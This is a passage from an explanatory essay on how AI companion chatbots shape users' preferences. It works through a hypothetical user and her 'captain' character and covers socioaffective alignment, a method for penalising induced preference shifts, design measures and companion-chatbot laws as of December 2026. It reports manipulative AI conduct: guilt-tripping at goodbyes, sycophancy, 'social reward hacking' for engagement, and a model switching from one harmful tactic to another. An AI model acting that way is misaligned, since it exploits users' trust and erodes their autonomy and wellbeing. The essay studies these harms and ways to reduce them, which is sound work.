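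L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about experiences that people can't fully imagine beforehand and that change what they care about, such as having a first child. People can't choose rationally by predicting how satisfied they will be, because they don't know what the experience will be like, and their values will have changed by the time they find out. If loving an AI is like this, Lena's scorn in January came from ignorance, and the scorn of people who have never tried it may come from ignorance too.

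However, experience can also lead someone to reject a relationship with an AI. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, quote a blogger who fell in love with a language-model character without meaning to. The blogger came to enjoy talking to it more than to 99% of people, and later described being "emotionally hijacked".

Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people are better off by their own judgement afterwards. Carroll and colleagues report an objection from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, that manipulation could pass this test by changing that judgement. Pettigrew asks that people approve of the nudge both before and after it. Before her first evening at the opera, Lena had no wish to love it, but she had agreed to let her friend try to interest her in it. If she downloaded the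 app only for sea stories, she never agreed to let the captain try to make her love him.

### The case for leaving the choice to users

These tests all let other people question what Lena says she wants, and those people could easily misuse that power. Carroll and colleagues recognise this danger even with Diana, who may have good reason to want the trainer to leave her alone. An official or a company that decided which attachments were authentic would be choosing a "privileged" set of preferences for millions of people, and could mistake an unusual way of living for a harmful one.

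A model without personalisation isn't neutral either, because small groups of paid raters determine how it behaves for everyone. Kirk and colleagues (2023) call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker". In one project, five contractors supplied half of the data, and in another about 20 workers supplied 80%. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) lists user autonomy among the benefits of personalisation, because people gain control over how a model treats them.

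Restricting companions may do the most harm to lonely people who find relief in them. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues cite reports of heartbreak after an operator changed its rules on sexual content, distress during routine maintenance, and grief when a service closed. Someone who wants to protect Lena from the captain would have to explain why her present suffering should count for less than a judgement about her authentic self.

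This is a good argument against forcing users to give up companions, but a weaker one for letting operators do as they like. Lena's choice can't fully justify the captain's behaviour if that behaviour helped produce the choice. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues suggest that users may come to feel indebted to a companion or want to please it, and people judge advice less well when it comes from someone they feel close to. The operator may also welcome the attachment. Replika's chief executive has asked how anyone could fail to fall in love with something that is always there and never criticises them.

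The grief is real and shows how attached people are, but it doesn't show whether the attachment is good for them. It also makes leaving harder. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues compare this with a failure of corrigibility, the principle that people should be able to modify or shut down an AI system without resistance. Users who feel strongly enough about a companion may be unwilling to delete it, even if it never pleads with them to keep it.

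The evidence on benefits is mixed. The month-long UK trial found no health benefit from relationship-seeking behaviour, but its participants matched the general population, so we can infer little from it about how companions affect very lonely people. This uncertainty is a reason to let users decide whether to have a companion.

Restricting how the operator's app may influence Lena doesn't require anyone to overrule her. If the app were barred from making her feel guilty when she says goodbye, she could still love the captain and talk to him every night. Alice's case is different because she set the restriction herself, so an assistant that enforces it follows one of her decisions over another.

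### Bounds on personalisation and socioaffective alignment

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues suggest dividing these decisions among three tiers, none of which can override a higher one. The law sets the outer limits for everyone, such as bans on child abuse material and incitement to genocide. Within those limits, each company or developer community sets its own policy, so one might allow a model with far-right or far-left views and another might not. Users control whatever remains, including style, reading level and memory.

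They relate this structure to several traditions in political philosophy. John Stuart Mill's harm principle would permit personalisation that harms nobody else, while an argument in the spirit of John Rawls might allow a model to represent a user's politics as long as it didn't threaten social stability. These ideas work well for deciding whether someone may have a racist chatbot, but they are less useful for Lena, whose captain breaks no law and harms no third party. The researchers list dependency among the risks of personalisation, but their tiers mainly limit what a model may produce, and a companion could stay within those limits while gradually changing what its user wants.

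Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues address this gap with "socioaffective alignment", which means aligning an AI system with a person's goals while accounting for how the system and the person change each other. The corresponding failure is "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that bring short-term reward, such as longer conversations or higher ratings, but harm the user's long-term wellbeing. They think it may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because people find unintended effects harder to guard against than deliberate deception.

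They pose three dilemmas, each linked to a basic need that psychologists have identified:

| Need | The dilemma | What it might mean for Lena |
|---|---|---|
| Competence, the sense of mastering something | Whether to satisfy present wishes or challenge them for later benefit | Comfort her about her manager, or help her prepare for the conversation she is avoiding |
| Autonomy, making choices that are one's own | How to preserve self-determination when the AI keeps shaping preferences | Check whether she would endorse the relationship if she saw how the captain had influenced her |
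| Relatedness, feeling connected to others | How to balance AI companionship with human relationships | Welcome the comfort he gives her, but notice if she stops seeing friends |

Judging a companion by these needs has an advantage over judging it by satisfaction, because the captain can make Lena more satisfied by changing what she wants without making her any better at dealing with her manager. But somebody has to decide that these needs count, so the approach is a form of the privileged objective and has the same risk of paternalism. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues reduce that risk by favouring evidence and rational argument over pressure, and by suggesting that a system should help people change if they have asked for it.

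The needs can also conflict, and the framework has no rule for weighing them. If the captain is the only one who makes Lena feel understood, encouraging her to spend less time with him might eventually bring her closer to other people or just leave her lonelier.

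## Reducing unwanted influence by design and by law

An operator can limit how the captain influences Lena without first deciding which of her preferences are authentic. The measures below appear in the order they take effect. They cover the signals the app records, the training objective, the model's memory, the character, the end of a conversation, and the checks a company makes afterwards.

### Asking later, and counting less

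If Lena rates a reply straight after reading it, her rating reflects how she felt at that moment. The app could instead ask her the next morning whether she was glad of the conversation, and train on that answer. The month-long UK trial suggests that training on the later answer would favour warmth less, because warm models' lead over cool ones shrank over the weeks.

Delayed ratings don't help with users who, like Bob, have already changed by the time they answer. They also provide less information than immediate ratings, because users answer fewer of them, people who have quit may not answer at all, and one rating for an evening's chat can't show which of thirty replies deserved it.

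A simpler step is to stop treating some behaviour, such as sending messages after a goodbye, as approval. Chai's experiment suggests that this needn't hurt the business, since the reward model that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. Apps that depend on advertising have more to lose, because shorter sessions leave less room for advertisements. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining companion chatbot*, reports that fewer than 5% of companion chatbot users pay for a subscription, which pushes operators towards advertising.

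### Predicting a shift and penalising it

Mixing reference data into each round of retraining limits narrowing but does not change the objective. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes changing it. The method forecasts, before deployment, how a recommendation policy would shift users' preferences, then trains the recommender to avoid shifts that depart from a chosen baseline.

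The forecast comes from a model of users, trained on records of the lists people saw and the items they picked. At each step, a neural network estimates a user's current preferences from their history. A fixed formula, similar to Bradley–Terry but for longer lists, uses that estimate to predict the next pick. Training compares the prediction with the actual pick, so the network has to learn how preferences change even though nobody observes them directly.

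To test a new policy, the researchers use this model to simulate how users would respond. The policy supplies a list, and the model simulates the user's pick, adds it to the user's history, and updates its estimate of the user's preferences. Repeating this many times for many users gives a forecast of how the policy would change their preferences.

The researchers don't try to define a bad shift. They pick baselines they trust to be reasonably safe and measure the distance from those. One baseline is the user's initial preferences, *w*<sub>0</sub>. The other is *w*<sub>t</sub><sup>rand</sup>, the preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that chose at random, which they call natural preference shifts. If *x*<sub>t</sub> holds the features of the item picked at step *t*, and *w*<sub>t</sub> is what the user prefers by then, the distance from a baseline is

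$$D=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[w_t\cdot x_t - w_t^{\text{safe}}\cdot x_t\right]$$

This is how much more the user values their picks than the baseline version of the same user would. The recommender then learns to maximise the expected total of

$$w_t\cdot x_t+\nu_1\,(w_0\cdot x_t)+\nu_2\,(w_t^{\text{rand}}\cdot x_t)$$

where ν<sub>1</sub> and ν<sub>2</sub> set the weight of each baseline. The experiments gave all three terms equal weight.

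Suppose that after weeks of shipwreck stories, Lena values another one at 0.9. In January she would have valued it at 0.1, and if she had been shown random stories instead, she would now value it at 0.2, so its total is 1.2. A funny sea story scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 in the same order, for a total of 1.6. Under the penalised objective, the system would choose the funny story, whereas it would choose the shipwreck story if the objective counted only her present taste.

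Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose tastes drifted by a rule borrowed from economics. They built the simulation so that users with certain tastes chose more predictably, which gave a recommender something to gain by moving people there. A recommender that planned ahead drove users towards one spot. One that looked only at the next pick did the same to a lesser degree. The table shows how much users valued their picks by each standard:

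| Recommender | By present preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next pick only, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
| Next pick only, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |

The penalty worked, but it reduced engagement. The paper describes engagement as slightly lower, but it fell by 30% for the recommender that plans ahead. That left it about 8% below engagement with the ordinary recommender, which looks only at the next pick.

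Those figures rely on perfect knowledge of how users change. When the researchers estimated the scores with the learned model instead, the penalised recommender still ranked above the unpenalised one, but the model overrated the unpenalised one. It put the last score in the first row at +2.05, when the true value was −1.09. An operator could safely use such a forecast to compare two policies, but would be unwise to treat it as proof that either is harmless.

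The objections in the later work on Bob and Alice also apply to the choice of baseline. For example, a penalty based on initial preferences would count Lena's love of opera as a fault. A random recommender also has some influence on users. The researchers accept that the method will penalise some harmless changes, and they use a weighted combination of several standards because they don't trust any single one.

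### What generated content would require

A recommender's log records what the user picked and passed over. A companion usually shows one reply, so its log contains no rejected alternatives. To infer preferences, the operator would have to occasionally offer two replies, or build a formula for how preferences produce other reactions, such as asking for a different reply. That formula matters because everything the method infers about preferences depends on it.

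The items need features too. For images, the 50 dimensions that PAT uses are already suitable. For a conversation, the features would have to cover the captain's manner as well as his subject, since his warmth and agreement may change Lena more than his talk of shipwrecks does.

Simulating the user is harder here than in a feed, where the simulated user only has to pick an item. Lena writes back, and her words determine what comes next. In PRISM-X, simulated users were poor stand-ins for particular people. The operator would also need histories from several versions of the captain, because a model trained on users of one warm version has no basis for predicting how a cool one would affect them. Each simulated history is also only ten steps long, which is a short time in a companionship.

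There is also no obvious random baseline for conversation, because people would soon stop talking to a model that produced random sentences. The nearest practical baseline is to give real people an ordinary model that stores nothing about them. Their choices on a test outside the app would show how preferences develop without personalisation and whether the forecasts are accurate.

### Memory and written controls

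An app can separate Lena's style preferences from its notes about her life. Her preferred language and sentence length are useful in almost every reply. A note such as "hurt by selfish sister" is useful when she wants help planning a family dinner, but harmful when she asks whether her sister was selfish. The system would first check whether a request needs the note, and leave it out if not.

OP-Bench showed that the most effective filters often prevent a model from recalling information it should use. Limiting memory may also do little to reduce attachment, since in the UK trial the model's manner did far more than its memory to make people see it as a friend.

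Written controls let users limit some of this influence themselves. The app could show Lena its notes, let her correct or delete them, and accept rules such as "don't take my side automatically", much as Facebook's feed now accepts written instructions. For someone like Alice, the app could apply a new rule immediately but make her wait a day to cancel it. The rule would then stay in place through a craving, but she could still change her mind.

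Many people probably won't use such controls, just as most writers left the AI's paragraphs unedited, and others will ask for things they don't then choose. Controls are still worth having because they make influence visible and reversible, but they aren't enough on their own.

### A cooler default and a plain goodbye

The best-tested design measure is to make models less relationship-seeking by default. In the UK trial, these cooler models left people less inclined to seek AI companionship than warmer ones did, with no detectable loss of helpfulness or health. People also found the cooler models less engaging, which is a drawback for some users and for operators that want to keep users happy.

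Linthicum reports that participants in a Stanford workshop favoured companions that serve as practice for human relationships. A chatbot's default personality could follow that principle while leaving users free to choose a warmer one. But offering that choice would undo part of the default's effect, since more than half of the people in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment chose the sycophantic chatbot.

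Operators lose less engagement by letting users leave without pressure. When Lena says goodnight, the app recognises it, and the captain says goodnight without a question, a teaser or a complaint. By De Freitas and colleagues' figures, an operator that gave up even the most effective tactic would lose only about ten seconds per conversation on average, because few conversations include a goodbye. The operator would also have to stop counting a farewell as a failed reply in training, or the next version may learn to delay users' departures again. Removing bad examples from the training data isn't a reliable substitute, since the model in the simulated booking test switched from one harmful tactic to another.

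### Keeping a group without personalisation

None of these measures shows whether the app is changing its users. To find out, an operator can keep a randomly chosen group of users on a version with no memory, no profile and no training on their own choices, and compare them with everyone else.

Suppose it assigns 1,000 new users to each version. Before they start, users see 20 pairs of human-written stories, one sad and one funny in each pair, and choose one story from each. Three months later, all of them, including those who have quit, choose from 20 new pairs outside the app.

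Counting how often each person picks the style they favoured at the start is better than measuring the average share of sad stories. If personalisation makes Lena's taste sadder and her neighbour's funnier, the average may not change. Some people will have favoured their starting style partly by chance and will drift back to their usual taste, but random assignment makes that equally likely in both groups.

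Say the operator expects 60% in the group without personalisation and 64% in the other, and that people's scores have a standard deviation, σ, of 25 points. With *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> people answering, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

$$1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}$$

If all 2,000 people answer, the margin of error is 2.2 points. More realistically, if 700 people in the personalised group and 600 in the other answer, the margin is 2.7 points. A measured difference of 4 points would then mean a true difference between 1.3 and 6.7 points, and a test of this size has about an 82% chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points.

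The people who don't answer could still overturn the result. If the 400 missing from the unpersonalised group would have scored 70%, and the 300 missing from the other group 64%, both groups would average 64% and the difference would disappear. Paying people to take the second test after they quit may be the operator's best use of money.

An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If personalisation moved 2% of users by 40 points and had no effect on everyone else, the average would rise by 0.8 points, and the operator would need about 15,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Large companies have that many users, but small ones would do better to look closely at the individuals who changed most.

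The comparison isolates the effect of personalisation, so detecting changes that the app causes in both groups would require a third group without the app. The operator also has to keep the personalised users' data out of the unpersonalised model, or the feedback loop will affect both groups. A positive result would show that personalisation strengthens existing tastes, but not whether users welcome that. The operator could ask them after showing them their earlier and later choices.

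Users in the comparison group get a less tailored product. PRISM-X suggests that this loss is small for an ordinary assistant, but it is probably larger for people who value being remembered.

### What the law requires as of December 2026

Most AI companion laws now in force deal with disclosure and self-harm. Two newer state laws go further, but only for minors, and their main requirements haven't taken effect.

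| Law | When it applies | Main duties or bans | Does it reach preference shaping? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Now | Say the chatbot is AI if users could be misled; a self-harm protocol; extra duties for known minors | No |
| New York, Article 47 | Since 5 November 2025 | Regular notices that the companion isn't human; a self-harm protocol | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Since February 2025 | No manipulative techniques that distort behaviour and cause significant harm | Partly, for all ages |
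| New York S9051-B | From 1 January 2027 | No flattery, claimed relationships or use of older personal information | Yes, for minors |
| California SB 1119 | Mostly from 1 July 2027 | Memory off by default, time limits, no excessive flattery | Yes, for minors |

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires operators to remind known minors to take a break at least every three hours and to take reasonable measures to keep sexual images from them. Operators must tell adults that a chatbot isn't human only if a reasonable person might think it was. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

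New York's older law defines an AI companion in terms close to the feedback loop, but it doesn't restrict any of the features it describes. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), an AI companion retains a user's preferences "to personalize the interaction and facilitate ongoing engagement". To meet the definition, it must also ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires the operator to have a protocol for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to help. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) adds a notice at the start of an interaction, at most once a day, and every three hours after that. These notices would not necessarily stop Lena from coming to love the captain.

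The newer New York law concerns the model's output. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists twelve unsafe features that operators may not offer to minors. With a 16-year-old user, the captain would break several of these rules because he is a fictional human character, implies a personal relationship, asks unprompted about her feelings, and remembers what she told him about her health or private life in an earlier session. The definition of a covered companion is broad enough to include general assistants. Operators may offer these features to adults only after checking their age. The state can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 28 October (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*), giving operators about nine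 weeks to comply.

California's new law relies more on defaults. Under the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the app must by default turn off push notifications and memory across conversations for minors, and limit their use to one hour per session and two hours a day. A parent can change these settings. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from discouraging breaks, simulating romantic interest, claiming a special understanding of the child or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. An operator that doesn't determine users' ages must apply the protections to everyone, including any adults.

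The same law deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors. California statutes normally take effect on 1 January, and the law sets no later date for the deletion. The requirement to remind minors every three hours to take a break therefore seems to lapse six months before its replacement begins.

Neither new state law regulates the training objective or requires operators to measure whether users' preferences change. The closest provision is California's limit on using a child's data beyond what is necessary to "provide or maintain" the service. It is unclear whether retraining a model on a child's reactions counts as maintaining the service.

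Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which covers adults, prohibits subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair someone's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique leads to a decision the person wouldn't otherwise have made and causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. An AI companion that used guilt to persuade a user to spend their savings could well fall under these rules. A gradual shift in a user's taste towards sad stories probably doesn't, because it involves no single decision and little provable harm.

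In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services. The draft would bar providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact or induce dependence. It would also require them to let users leave emotional companions easily and to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. These provisions cover adults. They address dependence more directly than the American disclosure laws do, and come closer to addressing preference shaping.

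Levy reported in late October 2026 that the US Congress was doing little to regulate AI. One Senate proposal, the GUARD Act, introduced in October 2025, would bar AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human. It would protect adults' preferences no more than the disclosure laws do. General consumer law may cover more. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer laws, alleging that its chatbot hurt children and deceived adults.

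### Objections from operators, and the replies

Before SB 1119 passed, the California Chamber of Commerce (2026) and four other trade groups opposed it unless legislators amended it. They argued that the March draft didn't distinguish harmful conduct from ordinary conversation, particularly where it banned "encouraging continued engagement". A captain who asks what happened next encourages engagement, as does any good teacher. The groups warned that operators who can't tell what the bill bans may withdraw tools altogether.

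Legislators accepted part of this. The final text bans chatbots from discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return frequently, behaviour that is easier to recognise. It ties privacy and discrimination to existing law, as the groups had asked, but keeps the standard that worried them most, severe emotional harm to "a reasonable child". It caps civil penalties at $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the law and said it preserved access to useful tools.

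The groups also objected to outside audits, saying that European rules had cost companies millions in fees and that even specialists disagree about how technology affects children. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded another complaint, that a companion bill would burden start-ups disproportionately, and a children's advocacy group's view that the same bill was too weak. The final law exempts companies with under $500 million in annual revenue from audits until 2032. This addresses the concern about start-ups, but it probably also exempts most dedicated companion apps, since Rijo puts total consumer spending on the whole category at $221 million up to July 2025.

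A stronger objection to New York's law is that it makes assistants less useful. If a general assistant can't use health information from an earlier session, it can't take a teenager's nut allergy into account when suggesting dinner. California's memory rule has an exception for information needed for a child's safety, and New York could adopt something similar through regulations. New York's flat ban on flattery is also broader than California's, which covers only praise out of proportion to the context.

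Free-speech challenges may decide how much of this regulation survives. According to the law firm Nelson Mullins, a presidential order of December 2025 created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, partly on First Amendment grounds. The free-speech argument is that a chatbot's replies are speech and that users have a right to receive them. One counterargument is that a statistical model's output isn't a person's expression. In May 2025, at an early stage of a suit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that its chatbot's output was protected speech, but that decision doesn't bind other courts.

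A narrower reply is that many of the rules govern how a product works, regardless of what the model says. This describes memory settings, notifications and time limits fairly well, but not bans on flattery or on stating personal opinions, because an official has to read the model's output to know whether it broke the law. If courts treat the two kinds of rule differently, New York's list is more open to legal challenge than California's defaults.

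For adults, the dispute is as much about paternalism as about speech. Participants in the workshop that Linthicum describes disagreed about how much intimacy a companion should be allowed to foster, and about when protecting adults becomes overruling them. A comparison group and a plain goodbye avoid most of that dispute because neither stops Lena from talking to the captain as long as she likes.
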